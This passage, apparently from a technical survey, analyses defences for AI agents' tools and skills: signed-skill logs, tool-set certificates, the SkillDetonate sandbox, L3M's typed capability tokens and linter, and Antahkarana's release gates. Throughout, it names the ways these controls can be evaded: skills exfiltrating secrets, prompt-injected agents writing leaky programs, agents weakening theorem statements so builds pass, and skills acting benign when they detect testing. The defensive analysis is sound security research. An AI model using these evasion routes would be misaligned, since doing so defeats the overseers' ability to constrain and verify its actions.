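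This addresses a real weakness of approval prompts, since people who see too many of them stop reading. But it also moves trust from the person who answers the prompts to the signer and the test, and the test has a narrow purpose. It compares the changes that actually happened to a set of files, D, with the actions that the log records as approved and carried out, S. The skill passes if every operation and target match:

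> D = S

The test fails if the log records the deletion of file 7 but file 8 has disappeared. It still passes when every file has been deleted, as long as the gate approved each deletion and the log recorded it. The test therefore checks the gate and the log more than whether the skill is harmless, so protection against destructive skills has to come from the signer's examination and the capability list.

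Metere ran 27,000 simulations. Of these, 5,400 had no fault, and each of the rest had one of four kinds of fault, such as a change that bypassed the gate. The comparison was correct in every run. However, each kind of fault produces a mismatch between D and S by definition, so this result mainly confirms that the program compares them correctly.

A second experiment used 4,816 harmful and 4,908 legitimate requests generated by ten families of language models. The open-source version blocked 76.3% of the harmful requests and none of the legitimate ones. With an additional behaviour monitor, it blocked 80.2% and 0.6%. Metere attributes the misses to requests that the models had failed to make recognisably harmful, and reports complete detection of the rest. But that result excludes requests whose operation and target look harmless, so a harmful message to an approved recipient might not count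 as a miss.

The most serious limitation is that D = S can still hold when a skill steals data. Reading a password file and sending its contents elsewhere changes none of the monitored files. The skills.sh campaign stole secrets this way. Metere acknowledges the limitation and leaves it to other controls, such as limits on outgoing traffic. Revocation during a session is also an open problem, because a skill can stay loaded after the operator stops trusting its signer.

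### Certificates for the whole set of tools

A user may have checked every skill separately without noticing that the agent has gained a new one. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, proposes a certificate for the complete set. For each tool or skill i, the certificate's issuer records an identifier, a version vᵢ, a hash hᵢ and a set of permissions Pᵢ, and then computes one hash of the whole list:

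> H_cert = SHA-256(the list of all (idᵢ, vᵢ, hᵢ, Pᵢ) in a standard order)

The certificate also names the language model and has an expiry date. When the agent asks to use a credential, such as the token for a calendar account, a verifier takes these steps:

1. It checks the chain of signatures back to a trusted person or organisation.
2. It computes the hash of the agent's current tools and compares it with H_cert.
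3. It checks that the credential is within the limits in the certificate.
4. It checks that nobody has revoked the certificate.

Suppose an agent has a certificate for a receipts skill and a calendar connector, and somebody adds a web browser. This expansion would otherwise be silent, but the hashes no longer match, so the agent visibly fails, losing access to its credentials until a person or organisation authorises the new set.

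Zhou tested a prototype on a group of five agents that used real language models. It detected all seven staged attacks, including an added tool and a tool with altered code, and raised no false alarms in 90 normal runs. The checks and records took about 10 milliseconds of a one-minute run. Ordinary login and tracing systems, which aren't designed to notice changes in an agent's tools, detected none of the seven. Nine further attacks were tried only in unit tests, which show that the algorithm rejects a prepared example but not that it would withstand a resourceful attacker.

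The guarantee also depends on what goes into the hash. For open-source tools, hᵢ is the hash of the source code. For closed tools, it covers only the public description, so the provider can change the program without changing the hash. Zhou suggests repeating earlier requests and comparing the answers. If all n randomly chosen repetitions match, one can conclude with confidence 1 − α that the share of requests with different answers is at most

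> ε = 1 − α^(1/n).

With 50 repetitions and 99% confidence, this share could still be about 9%. An attacker whose change affects only one request in a thousand would probably pass.

A tool that runs arbitrary code is a further problem, because the certificate records that the agent has a shell but does not limit what the shell can do. The verifier also needs an accurate list of the current tools. In a version that keeps the list private, the agent computes the hash itself, so a compromised agent could presumably submit the old list unless something else prevents it.

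Frequent updates create pressure to weaken the scheme. Ten tools with weekly updates would need about 520 certificate operations a year. Zhou proposes reducing this burden by approving ranges of versions and renewing certificates automatically. However, a certificate that covers every version from 2.0 up to 3.0 allows new code in without a new decision, which fixing the version was meant to prevent. Certificate issuers are also in the TCB, since Zhou assumes that they are honest and uncompromised.

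### Running a skill before installing it

Both proposals still need somebody to decide whether a skill is safe. Automated scanners are one source of evidence, and security firms already use them on large numbers of skills. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026), for example, draws on an analysis of 35,878 submitted skills. But scanners that only read a skill's files miss many disguised malicious skills.

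*Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents SkillDetonate, a tool that runs a skill and observes its effects. An ordinary agent follows the skill's instructions in a sandbox, where a substitute file system controls what the agent can read.

1. The skill can read its own files normally. If it tries to open a sensitive file, such as a private key, it receives a unique marker in place of the contents. Other files outside the skill appear not to exist.
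2. The tool follows the marker between files, programs and the text that the model reads and writes. Using eBPF programs in the Linux kernel, it records which processes read and write which files, so it can follow the data even if a program encrypts it.
3. If the skill creates new instruction files while it runs, the tool gives them to the agent to carry out as well.
4. The tool reports the skill as malicious if marked data goes to an address that is not on an approved list, if the skill writes outside permitted folders, or if it installs or runs a program from an untrusted source.

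The verdict depends on these effects, not on the model's assessment of the skill. Ji and colleagues tested the tool on 150 synthetic malicious skills, each in its original form and two disguised forms. It detected 96.7% of them and wrongly flagged 2% of the harmless skills. With a fourth form, which used a disguise developed by other researchers, the detection rate was 94.8%. On 622 real malicious skills, again in three forms, it was 87.3%. The researchers started with 703 real skills but excluded those whose harmful effect they could not reproduce in a single Linux sandbox.

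They also removed parts of the tool to find out what each contributed. Without the markers, the tool still detected 95.8% of the synthetic attacks, but false alarms rose from 2% to 16%, because a harmless skill may also open a sensitive file or use the network. When it stopped carrying out newly created instructions, detection fell to 74.7%.

Most of the real skills that escaped detection did so because the test agent read the harmful instruction but did not follow it, though a different model on the user's machine might. Others needed a server or an account that the sandbox lacked, and a few ran out of time. A skill may also behave well because it detects the test. *Cloak and Detonate* therefore recommends more realistic sandboxes and repeated runs with different wording. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), which describes another sandbox for skills, likewise warns that one run without harmful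 actions does not show that a skill is benign.

Each test took about 153 seconds, so one sandbox could test 500 skills in roughly 21 hours. That would have barely kept up with new submissions in early February, without counting updates. Testing only some skills saves time but relies on the method used to select them. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) describes an earlier project that collected 98,380 skills and ran only the 4,287 that a preliminary scan had marked as suspicious, so any malicious skills the scan missed were never tested in the sandbox.

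A test result also applies only to the version tested. The Paperclip skills would rightly have passed on 5 July, so a registry needs to tie each result to a content hash and repeat the test when the hash changes.

Consider a registry with 10,000 skills, of which 8% are malicious, roughly the share that Koi found on ClawHub. If SkillDetonate performs as it did on the real skills, it catches 698 of the 800 malicious ones and misses 102. It also rejects about 184 harmless skills. Of those that pass, about 1.1% are malicious. For a user who installs 20 skills at random, the chance of at least one malicious skill is

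> without the test: 1 − 0.92²⁰ ≈ 81%
>
> with the test: 1 − 0.989²⁰ ≈ 20%.

This is a large improvement for two and a half minutes of computing per skill, although attackers who adapt to the test would reduce it. A 20% chance is still too high to give the user's full rights to every skill that passes, so a tested skill also needs a sandbox when it is in use.

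## L3M: agents that write their own typed tools

An agent that writes its own tools does not depend on skills written by strangers, but the language model writing them may have just read a hostile web page. The reason to allow it anyway is that a tool can save calls to the model. Suppose a user asks a coding agent every morning for a list of unfinished work, which programmers mark in their files with the word TODO. Without a tool for this, the agent has to request and read the files one after another, and each round requires another call to the model. A short program could do the whole search in one step.

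*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) presents a runtime from Amazon that lets an agent add such a program without asking anyone. The runtime and the agents' tools are both written in Lean 4, whose type checker handles both programs and mathematical proofs. A program's type states which kinds of effect it may have, so the type serves as a request for permission. If the code has any other effect, the type checker rejects it. Like the eBPF verifier, L3M does most of its checking before a program runs, but it requires the program to declare what it needs, much as proof-carrying code requires the supplier to provide the proof.

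### Tokens that only one module can make

Every L3M agent has a grant, a record of what it may do, such as which hosts on the internet it may contact and whether it may start other agents. When the agent starts, the runtime creates a capability token for each kind of authority in the grant. The definition of the network token, without its comments, is short:

```
structure NetCap where
  private mk ::
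  floor : TrustFloor
```

The first line introduces a type of token called `NetCap`. The last line gives every token a `floor`, the set of hosts it covers. The security comes from the middle line, which names the constructor, the function that makes a token, and marks it private, so only code in the same module can call it. A tool in another module can use a token it receives, but a tool that tries to make one covering more hosts does not compile.

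Tokens are useful only if there is no way to reach the network without one. L3M groups the operations that touch the outside world into effect classes, and the network class has a single operation:

```
class NetEffects (m : Type → Type) where
  fetch : NetCap → HttpRequest → m (Except NetError HttpResponse)
```

To call `fetch`, a tool must supply a token and a request, and it gets back a response or an error. The letter `m` stands for the environment the tool will run in. The tool's author doesn't know what `m` is, so the code can use only the operations of the classes it receives. If `NetEffects` is the only class it receives, the tool can affect the outside world only by fetching.

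A trusted module called a provider carries out the request. L3M's web-fetch tool checks the address against the hosts in the token, and the provider then checks it again. For files, the second check also catches a path that the first would miss, one that looks harmless but leads through a symbolic link (a kind of shortcut) to a folder the agent must not access. The file provider refuses to follow such links.

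The runtime shows the model only the tools for which the agent has tokens, so an agent without network access never sees a network tool. In L3M, unlike in the calendar example, both the tools shown to the model and the agent's authority depend on the tokens the agent has been granted.

### From a file to a tool

To add the TODO counter, the agent writes `todos.lean` in its own program folder. This is an ordinary edit and needs no approval. The next time the agent starts, the runtime runs three checks on the file.

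1. **The seal.** The file must consist of a single expression, and everything that the expression depends on must be safe. It may not make tokens, call the operating system directly or use functions with a hidden native implementation.
2. **The type.** The expression must have the type `ToolProgram`, which includes a list of the effect classes the program uses, called its footprint. The counter lists only `FsReadEffects`, for reading files.
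3. **The surface.** The footprint may contain only classes that L3M permits for agent-written programs, and the agent must hold tokens for all of them.

The counter passes and appears in the model's menu as `Program_todos`. It can read only the agent's own folders, and it runs without review because reading changes nothing.

Before elaborating a file, L3M's seal examines the file's shape and rejects anything with tactics or options. Elaboration works out in full what the abbreviated source code stands for, and Lean has to do this before it can check a program's type. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that tactics and other code that runs during elaboration can perform arbitrary actions, so a malicious file could do damage before the type check rejected it.

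The seal also limits axioms, statements that Lean accepts without proof, to the three that are standard in its logic. This rules out `sorry`, a placeholder for a part not yet written. Lean accepts `sorry` in place of a value of any type, including a token.

For the second and third checks, let U be the set of effect classes that the code really uses, F its declared footprint, A the eleven classes permitted for programs, and G the classes for which the agent has tokens. The type check establishes the first relation below and the surface check the second:

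> U ⊆ F ⊆ A ∩ G

The table applies the three checks to some variants of the counter.

| What the program does | Footprint | The agent's tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts TODOs | Reading files | Files | Becomes a tool |
| Also calls Lean's own function for writing files | Reading files | Files | Fails the seal |
| Also fetches a web page | Reading files | Files and one host | Fails the type check |
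| Also fetches a web page | Reading files, network | Files | Does not appear in the menu |
| Also fetches a web page | Reading files, network | Files and one host | Becomes a tool that can contact that host |

In the third row, the program fails even though the agent may use the network. `ToolProgram` makes the operations of a class available only if the footprint lists that class, so the type checker rejects the call to `fetch`. A reader can therefore tell what the program can do from the footprint and the grant, without reading the code.

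A new program is limited by the grant, which may allow more than the existing tools do. The built-in web-fetch tool only sends requests that retrieve a page, but the underlying operation takes the kind of request as a separate field. A sealed program could presumably submit a form to the same host, unless the provider refuses. Someone who granted access to a host because the only network tool was a page reader might not expect this.

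A program can also outlast the session in which the agent wrote it. If a web page tricks the agent into saving a program that declares network access while the agent has none, the program stays out of the menu. But if the user adds a host to the grant a month later, the program will appear the next time the agent starts, without anyone having decided to allow it. It still cannot exceed the new grant, but a user should probably look through the saved programs before widening a grant.

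The seal excludes functions that Lean has not shown to terminate, so a program cannot contain an endless loop of its own, but it can still run for a very long time. L3M makes no claims about denial of service, so a sealed program remains in the TCB for availability.

### Programs that read and send

The last program in the table can read every file in the agent's folders and contact a host. It also runs without review. L3M reviews a call only if the runtime cannot undo it and no token limits its reach, and here a token limits the call to a named host. A manipulated model could write a version that puts the contents of a private file into the address it requests. Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge that limiting the destination does not make every disclosure there acceptable. They have designed a way to label data and measure how much of each kind leaves an agent, but the current version of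 L3M does not include it.

What a user can do now is divide the work between two agents. One has the private files and no network access, and the other has network access and no private files. They communicate only through L3M's internal mail. Let S be the private files, E everything that the second agent sends out, and Z the public information available to both. If the first agent's messages have a fixed total length of k bytes, and the second can learn about S in no other way, then the information about S in E satisfies

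> I(S; E | Z) ≤ 8k bits.

With 200 bytes of mail, at most 1,600 bits can leak, no matter how many pages the second agent visits. L3M does not enforce the fixed length, and the timing and number of messages could reveal more.

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem inside a single program. Its system, TACIT, has agents write code in Scala 3, another language with a powerful type system. Secret data reaches the program in a sealed container. The program may apply a function to the contents, but the compiler accepts only functions that have no access to files, the network or anything else outside themselves, and the result stays in the container. The same program can therefore summarise a confidential contract and fetch a web page without being able to send the contract anywhere. TACIT trusts the Scala compiler, its own library,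 the software that runs the compiled code and, in some configurations, a language model on the user's machine. Programmers can also exempt a library module from the checks by marking it as safe, which adds that module to the TCB. In the paper's experiments, agents wrote code under these restrictions with no significant loss in performance.

### The sealing linter

The three checks apply to programs that agents write. L3M's own developers could also break the scheme, for instance by adding a direct call to the operating system in a built-in tool because it was convenient. Only a short list of modules, which the developers call the ring, may make such calls. At every build, a program called the sealing linter goes through the other modules and stops the build if it finds any of the following:

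- code that makes a token outside the token's own module, even indirectly through a default value or a native implementation;
- a file write, the start of another program, or a read of environment variables;
- unsafe code or a new axiom, except in the modules whose job is to evaluate programs from outside.

The linter reads elaborated code, in which every name refers to a specific function. Suppose a developer gives Lean's function `IO.FS.writeFile` the new name `save` and calls `save` from a calendar tool. A text search for `writeFile` would find nothing in the calendar tool, but the linter would still find the call.

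This directly tests that ordinary modules remain outside the trusted core, and HCP's benchmark has no such test. In L3M, a developer who wants the calendar tool to write files directly has to add its module to the ring. Expanding the ring may still be a bad idea, but a reviewer can see it as a change to a short list.

According to Eisenach and colleagues, the linter does not prove that code outside the ring has no effects on the outside world. Their list of forbidden operations omits reading files, which matters for confidentiality. The linter also does not check for growth inside the ring, so a provider could expand from 200 lines to 2,000 and the build would still succeed. A simple addition would be to record the size of each ring module and require approval when it increases.

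No one has proved the linter correct either. The claim that nobody can forge a token depends on the linter, so a mistake in it could let an ordinary module make tokens unnoticed. The linter therefore fails the test for leaving the TCB and remains part of it.

### What L3M trusts

Eisenach and colleagues treat the model, all tool results, the contents of every code repository and all plugins as untrusted. They assume that an attacker has already taken control of the model through some text it read, and ask what the model can then do. Their trusted base has these parts:

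- the person who writes the first grant and answers requests for approval;
- Lean's kernel, which checks proofs, and its compiler;
- six small C files that make the system calls;
- the Linux kernel;
- the programs that the runtime starts, which are `git`, `tmux`, `unshare` and `timeout`;
- a fixed set of certificate authorities, which vouch for the identity of websites;
- the model provider's interface;
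- the settings and the ledger of grants, which L3M keeps in a shared Git repository.

Eisenach and colleagues give no line counts, so the size of this base cannot be compared with that of seL4's kernel or NanoBot's core. Their list also omits the modules in the ring and the linter, which both belong on it. They do say elsewhere that they trust the providers.

The compiler is on the list because, as *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains, accepting a proof about a program requires trusting only the kernel, but relying on the compiled program to behave as proved also requires trusting the compiler. For some functions, Lean also lets a programmer supply a faster replacement in another language. The computer then runs the replacement, but the proof covers only the original, so someone has to make sure the two are equivalent. On some processors, seL4 avoids the need to trust the compiler because it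 has proofs about its machine code.

The list includes the model provider's interface even though L3M assumes that the model is hostile. The provider sees every file that the agent passes to the model, so it is in the TCB for the confidentiality of those files. It is apparently not in the TCB for the limits on what the agent can do, because a dishonest provider could make the model request anything and the agent still could not act outside its grant.

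If the checks work as intended, a new sealed program adds nothing to this base. In the calculation for eBPF, v stood for the average number of trusted lines that each new program required. Here v is zero as long as programs need only the eleven existing effect classes. A program that must read a temperature sensor, for example, needs a new class and a new provider, and the provider joins the trusted core. Whether L3M's core stays small over several years will depend on how often programs need new providers.

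### The theorems and their limits

L3M's developers proved theorems about many of the individual checks, and the code does not build if a change breaks one of these proofs. The table shows what some of the main theorems cover.

| Claim | What the proof covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| File tools stay inside the agent's folders | The text of a path | Symbolic links, which the provider checks when the tool runs |
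| An agent receives only the tokens in its grant | The creation of tokens when the agent starts | Forgery, which the linter is supposed to prevent |
| Sealed programs use only permitted functions | Functions and other constants that the program names directly | Whatever those depend on, the elaborator and the providers |
| Some calls always go to review | Calls that the runtime cannot undo and no token limits | Other review settings; whether the review reaches the right verdict |
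| The runtime can undo an edit | The restoration of the file's earlier contents | Whether Git returns exactly the data it stored, which the theorem assumes |

The third row matters most for a system that extends itself. Suppose the TODO counter calls a function `findAll`, which calls `scan`, and `scan` has a flawed native implementation. The seal is meant to examine indirect dependencies such as `scan`, but the theorem covers only `findAll`, which the program names directly. The theorem also relies on the environment's record of which constants are safe.

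Another theorem shows that any file that passes the shape check contains no forbidden syntax. But no theorem covers the whole path from the file to the finished tool. Eisenach and colleagues argue that the checks together confine a malicious program, and they have tests for this, but they say they have not proved it. In particular, there is no proof that a malicious file cannot affect the computer while L3M is loading it.

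The Lean Language Reference classes unreviewed AI-generated programs as potentially malicious. For high-risk cases, such as unaligned AI, it recommends building the code in a sandbox and checking the exported proof outside it. A sealed program is unreviewed AI-generated code by design, so it would make sense to run the loading step in a sandbox too. The shape check would then not be the only protection for the elaborator against a hostile file.

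All of this assumes that the human has not granted the permission L3M calls "wild", which gives the agent a shell outside any sandbox. With that permission, the agent has the authority of the shell, as in the NanoBot case. A manipulated model could use the shell to rewrite its own grant, and only the review, which itself depends on the settings, could stop it.

The theorems are also part of L3M's source code, which an agent may be asked to improve. A change that violates a theorem does not build, but an agent could get it to build by weakening the theorem's statement. Eisenach and colleagues therefore recommend that someone other than the agent making the changes control the theorem statements, the permitted assumptions and the criteria for success. Without that separation, a successful build shows only that the code satisfies the theorems as currently stated.

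### Narrower grants for child agents

An agent can start child agents to share its work, and so can a sealed program if the grant allows it. No agent can change its own grant, but an agent could escape its limits by delegating if a child could receive more authority than its parent. When a parent asks to start a child, the runtime therefore reads the parent's grant from the ledger and refuses the request if the child's grant would exceed it.

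The developers proved that each descendant has at most the top agent's grant plus the branches and mail of every agent in between. They first tried to prove that every agent in the tree stays within the top agent's grant, but found a counterexample one level down. A child may receive access to its parent's own Git branches, which the parent's stored grant does not list because the parent has them automatically.

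The theorem allows a descendant to hold a right that one of its ancestors lacks. For example, if the top agent has network access, its child does not, and the child starts a grandchild, the top agent may later give the grandchild network access directly, because L3M compares a new grant with the issuer's own. The theorem also stops applying if a human issues a new grant lower in the tree, since nothing limits what a human may give.

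Parents lend their children a budget in the same way, counted in calls to the model. If a parent with limit L lends amounts c₁ to cₙ and has r left, then

> c₁ + … + cₙ + r ≤ L.

A parent with 100 calls can lend its children 30 and 50 and keep 20. The proof covers a single round of loans. A whole session, in which children return unused calls and parents lend them again, would require a further proof.

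Narrow grants also allow a safer way of reading untrusted text. Suppose an agent sorts bug reports that anyone can write. It can use a sealed program that fetches a report, starts a child agent with no access to the project or the network, and asks the child whether the report describes a fault in a particular part of the software. The program converts the reply into "yes", "no" or "unclear" and passes on only that word. An attacker who takes over the child through the report gains an agent that can do almost nothing, and can influence the parent by at most

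> log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits

per report, provided that delays and failures reveal nothing more. The answer may still be wrong, so the parent should not take any drastic step because of a single "yes". The arrangement also does nothing for an agent that fetches the same page itself.

### The cost in completed work

Eisenach and colleagues tested how much useful work an agent can do under these limits by running L3M on 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent works in a container and automatic tests grade the result. They compared it with Claude Code with all its permission checks switched off. Every configuration used Claude Opus 5 and had three attempts of up to 75 minutes at each task. The first column of figures gives the share of tasks the agent solved at least once.

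| Configuration | Tasks solved | Model calls per successful attempt | Tokens per successful attempt, in millions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, no permission checks | 59.5% | 53.0 | 4.43 |
| L3M with a shell, no review | 41.7% | 53.2 | 7.70 |
| L3M with a shell, disputed calls approved | 40.5% | 100.9 | 12.10 |
| L3M with a shell, disputed calls rejected | 43.2% | 107.3 | 12.81 |
| L3M without a shell | 27.0% | 53.3 | 7.74 |
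| L3M without a shell or agent-written programs | 24.3% | 41.5 | 6.17 |

Without a shell, the runtime can undo each tool's effects or a token limits them, so the agent needs no review. Eisenach and colleagues point out that it still solved about two thirds as many tasks as with the shell. Its successful attempts fell proportionally more, from 34 to 18, and it solved fewer than half as many tasks as Claude Code. The 41.7% matches 15 of 36 tasks but no whole number out of 37, so one task seems to be missing from that row.

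Some of the performance gap between L3M and Claude Code has little to do with security. L3M solved fewer tasks even with a shell and no review, and nobody had yet tuned its prompts or tool descriptions when the paper appeared on 30 September 2026. The researchers also chose tasks that Claude Code typically finished within an hour, which may have favoured it. Claude Code's shell could reach the network, whereas L3M's standard shell tool cannot.

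In the two configurations with review, a second, cheaper model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged each shell call. If it flagged a call, the agent could withdraw the call, choose another tool or justify its choice. About 90% of the calls ended with a verdict of "safe", and in about 6% of cases the agent switched to a tool that needed no review. Only 2.4% ended in a dispute that a human would normally settle. The reviews roughly doubled the number of model calls and had no clear effect on success. They would spare a user most approval prompts, but they are not a fully independent check because the reviewer reads the agent's own explanation.

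The programs that agents wrote for themselves made little difference. The increase from 24.3% to 27.0% is one additional task out of 37, and five of the 18 successful attempts without a shell used such a program. Successful attempts also needed more model calls when programs were available, although the two sets of attempts are not the same and the prompt did not encourage agents to write programs. A benchmark of separate tasks is probably a poor test of the idea, because a program such as a TODO counter saves little work the first time it is used and more each time it is reused.

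None of these runs included an attack. They measure how much the restrictions hinder the agents, and the evidence that the restrictions hold comes from the theorems, the linter and the developers' own tests. In an experiment with HCP, Liu removed one check at a time and looked for attacks that then succeeded. A similar experiment would be especially useful for the loading step, where the proofs are weakest.

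## Antahkarana: release tests for every new capability

L3M's linter checks the boundary of the trusted core at every build, but L3M appeared only in September 2026, so nobody yet knows how its core will change as developers add features. Antahkarana, an open-source agent runtime in Python, has a longer record. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) describes a method in which developers must write an acceptance test for each new capability before they write its code, and every release must pass all earlier tests again. The original safety rules remained unchanged through six further releases. This is a good sign, but the code those rules depend on could still have grown.

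### Acceptance tests before code

In Antahkarana the model can propose an action but cannot carry it out. Each proposal goes to a checker called the control ring, which considers the kind of action and a risk score and returns one of four verdicts, from "allow" to "hard-block". If it allows the action, it issues a capability token that works once and only for that action. Effectors, the programs that carry out actions such as sending an email, should do nothing without such a token. This is the main invariant, INV-1:

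> an effector carries out action a in tick t ⇒ the ring allowed a in tick t and issued a matching, unexpired token

A tick is one cycle of the runtime.

Soni calls the acceptance tests for a capability a release gate. Each gate must test a claim that a measurement could disprove, and a program must decide whether the gate passes. One gate tests the claim that instructions hidden in outside text never cause a real action. In its test, none of 432 attacks against a model with 7 billion parameters succeeded. If future attacks resemble these, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.7% would succeed, but attackers who study the system and adapt could succeed more often.

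Writing the test first is especially useful when a system changes itself, because the system then cannot influence the standard it must meet. Antahkarana can propose changes to its own policy, but the proposal format can express only policy rules, such as a threshold or a blocked category, and cannot refer to the code that judges the proposals. Changes that make the policy stricter can take effect automatically, while changes that loosen it need a person's approval. In one demonstration, the system lowered its risk-score threshold for notifying a person from 0.80 to 0.59. A proposal must also include a prediction of its effect, and the runtime closes the proposal if the prediction is wrong.

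### A second path, worked by hand

A program called a model checker tests INV-1 by going through every state that a simplified model of the runtime can reach. In a very small, invented model, for example, the only action an agent can take is to create a calendar event.

```
Idle --request--> Asked --allow--> Authorised --act--> Done with a token
                    |
                    +----refuse--> Refused
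```

The agent returns to Idle from the two end states. The invariant holds if no path leads to a sixth state, "Done without a token". The checker starts at Idle and searches in rounds:

1. From Idle it reaches Asked.
2. From Asked it reaches Authorised and Refused.
3. From Authorised it reaches Done with a token.
4. It finds no new states, so it stops.

All five reachable states are safe. Now a developer adds a tool that imports events from a file. To save work, the tool contacts the calendar company directly instead of sending each event through the ring. The diagram gains two arrows:

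```
Asked   --import--> Done without a token
Refused --import--> Done without a token
```

The checker now reaches the forbidden state in the second round and reports the path from Idle to Asked to Done without a token. It has already examined every state reachable in one step, so this is the shortest path to a violation. The developer can fix the tool by making it only read the file and then request each event in the normal way.

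However, the checker found the flaw only because somebody drew the new arrows. If the developer adds the import tool to the code but not to the diagram, the checker visits the same five states as before and reports no flaw.

### 291 states and three broken models

Soni's model includes ticks, verdicts, tokens, an effector and the commands of a supervisor that can pause or stop an agent. INV-1 held in all 291 reachable states, as did two supporting rules, INV-4 and INV-5. INV-4 forbids an agent from acting in any tick after the supervisor has paused or stopped it, and INV-5 allows each token to work only once.

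A checker with a bug that hides every violation would give the same result, so Soni also runs the checker on three deliberately broken models. It found an action without a token in 4 steps, an agent that escaped the supervisor in 8 steps, and a token that worked twice in 5 steps. These tests are part of the regular suite, so the suite would fail if a later change disabled the checker.

Other tests and safeguards need the same treatment. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes a project in which AI agents wrote formally verified programs to check the answers of automated solvers. The project deliberately introduced faults to see whether its checks would stop them. None of the 44 faults aimed at a proof checker and a translation validator got through. Of the 17 aimed at the ordinary tools that enforced the project's rules, 14 got through, including all seven that were tests that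 could never fail. The repaired tools stopped all 17, but Philipp points out that this does not show they would stop the next variant.

Trace replay is meant to keep the model consistent with the code. A trace records what the runtime did, and the test suite checks whether the model permits the same sequence of steps. If the import tool created an event without a token and the trace recorded this, the model would reject the trace and the build would fail. In Soni's test, the model accepted one million legal traces and rejected a hand-made trace that contained a bypass.

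The million traces were synthetic, so they mainly show that the model does not forbid legitimate behaviour. They are weak evidence about what the runtime does. Replay also depends on complete records. If the import tool uses its own network library and logs nothing, the trace contains only a harmless request. Antahkarana also monitors the invariants while it runs, but it only samples events. L3M's linter inspects the code itself, so it does not depend on tools to report their own actions.

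### The record over six releases

Soni developed the controls on actions through an initial six gates, after which Antahkarana had 122 tests. Six more releases brought the total to 563. The table shows what each stage added.

| Stage | New capabilities | New invariants | States checked | Broken models caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First six gates | The ring, tokens, supervisor and policy changes | 6 | 291 | 3 |
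| Release 1 | Model serving, answers that cite stored evidence, nightly compression of memory | 0 | None added | None added |
| Release 2 | Lasting memory, with deletion that also removes whatever the agent derived from a fact | 4 | 273 | 4 |
| Release 3 | An agent that plans and uses several tools at once | 5 | 273 | 5 |
| Release 4 | Declining to answer when unsure; a log with signatures meant to resist quantum computers | 6 | Sampled tests instead | 6 |
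| Release 5 | Many agents at once, signed skills, a sandbox for each agent | 5 | 148 | 15 |
| Release 6 | Self-improvement, and limits on where its results may go | 6 | 72 and 8 | 7 |

Soni considers the first of these releases the most telling, because it added three capabilities without a new invariant. If every feature needed its own rule, developers would soon give up the method. The argument works for actions, because a served model still has to send its proposals through the ring and so is already covered by INV-1.

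The approach works less well for memory. Release 1 began compressing the agent's memory every night, but only release 2 added an invariant that compression must not lose retrievable content. So when a release adds no new invariant, the old ones may be sufficient, or nobody may have stated the property that the new feature could break.

The exhaustive check also covers less than the table suggests. It tests three of the original six invariants. Ordinary tests cover the other three, including the rule about stricter policies and the completeness of the log. The exhaustive check would also miss any flaw that needs more agents or tokens than the model contains.

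The model also leaves out the learned function that calculates the risk score. INV-1 requires the ring's approval for every action, but does not require that approval to be correct. If the function gives a harmful action a low score, the ring issues a valid token, the effector acts and INV-1 still holds. The function is therefore part of the TCB for the property "no harmful action", though not for "no action without a token".

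Release 6 was tested with a small real model, which raised its accuracy on unseen questions from 20% to 70% by adopting a strategy it had proposed. The gate rejected another candidate that had only made the model more confident. The property that only real improvements take effect depends on the program that grades the answers, so that program is in the TCB for this property. The added checks took 0.021 milliseconds per request, compared with about 270 for the model's answer, so speed is not a good reason to leave them out.

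All these figures come from a single author testing their own software. Soni acknowledges this and plans a public challenge for outside attackers, which had not finished when the paper appeared. In *A Contract-Centered Architecture for Scalable and Manageable Agentic Runtimes*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) regard the record as empirical evidence that a fixed boundary can absorb new capabilities. They also note that the verification covers a bounded model and the path from request to action inside a single runtime.

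### The same invariants with more trusted code

The TCB for an invariant can grow while the invariant and its tests stay the same.

A new effector can enlarge the TCB without changing the model. INV-1 holds only if each effector refuses to act without a token. An attacker who rewrote the email effector could remove that check and send messages without a token, so the effector is in the TCB for INV-1. If the next release adds a payment effector with its own access to a bank account, that effector joins the TCB too. The model still has 291 states, because its effector always behaves as specified.

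The tokens may make this worse. Antahkarana protects them with an HMAC, a code created and checked with the same secret key. If the effectors check tokens themselves, each needs the key, and a hostile effector could use it to forge tokens for the others. A public-key signature, which Antahkarana already uses for skills, would avoid this.

Release 5 requires every skill to have a card, signed by its publisher, that lists the skill's capabilities, so the runtime needs code to read the card and check the signature. Whether this code joins the TCB for INV-1 depends on where it runs. In the invented example below, the card reader has 250 lines and the signature library has 4,000.

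| Arrangement | What joins the TCB for "no action without a token" |
|---|---|
| The card check and the skill each run in a separate sandbox | Any new code that starts them and reads their replies |
| The card check runs in the ring's process, the skill in a sandbox | The card reader and signature library, 4,250 lines |
| Both run in the ring's process | The same 4,250 lines, every skill, and everyone whose signature the runtime accepts |

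All three arrangements could pass the same acceptance tests, because each rejects any skill with a bad signature and any action without a token. In the third, however, a signed skill could read the key from the ring's memory and issue its own tokens.

Code that reads files is easy to overlook because it seems too simple to be dangerous. In Philipp's project, a reviewer tested a trusted parser by introducing 18 small faults, one at a time. The agents' own tests missed 15 of them, three of which could have led the system to accept a false result. It took 101 new tests to catch all 18. In another case, the agents' tests passed even though two trusted programs divided the same text into symbols differently, and a crafted input exploited the difference to get a false claim certified.

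### A risk signal that can only tighten a decision

Release 5 also added classifiers that look for jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions), unsafe content and forbidden topics. Their results can raise the risk score that the ring sees but never lower it. One formula with this property takes the maximum. If r is the original score and s₁ to sₙ are the classifiers' scores, then

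> R = max(r, s₁, …, sₙ) ≥ r.

Suppose the ring allows an action only when R is below 0.6, and r is 0.3. If a hostile classifier returns 0, R stays at 0.3 and the action goes ahead, as it would have without the classifier. If it returns 1, the ring blocks the action. No value it returns can make the ring allow an action it would otherwise have blocked. The classifier is therefore outside the TCB for INV-1 and for any other property that only an additional action could break, provided that it runs behind an isolation boundary and returns only a number.

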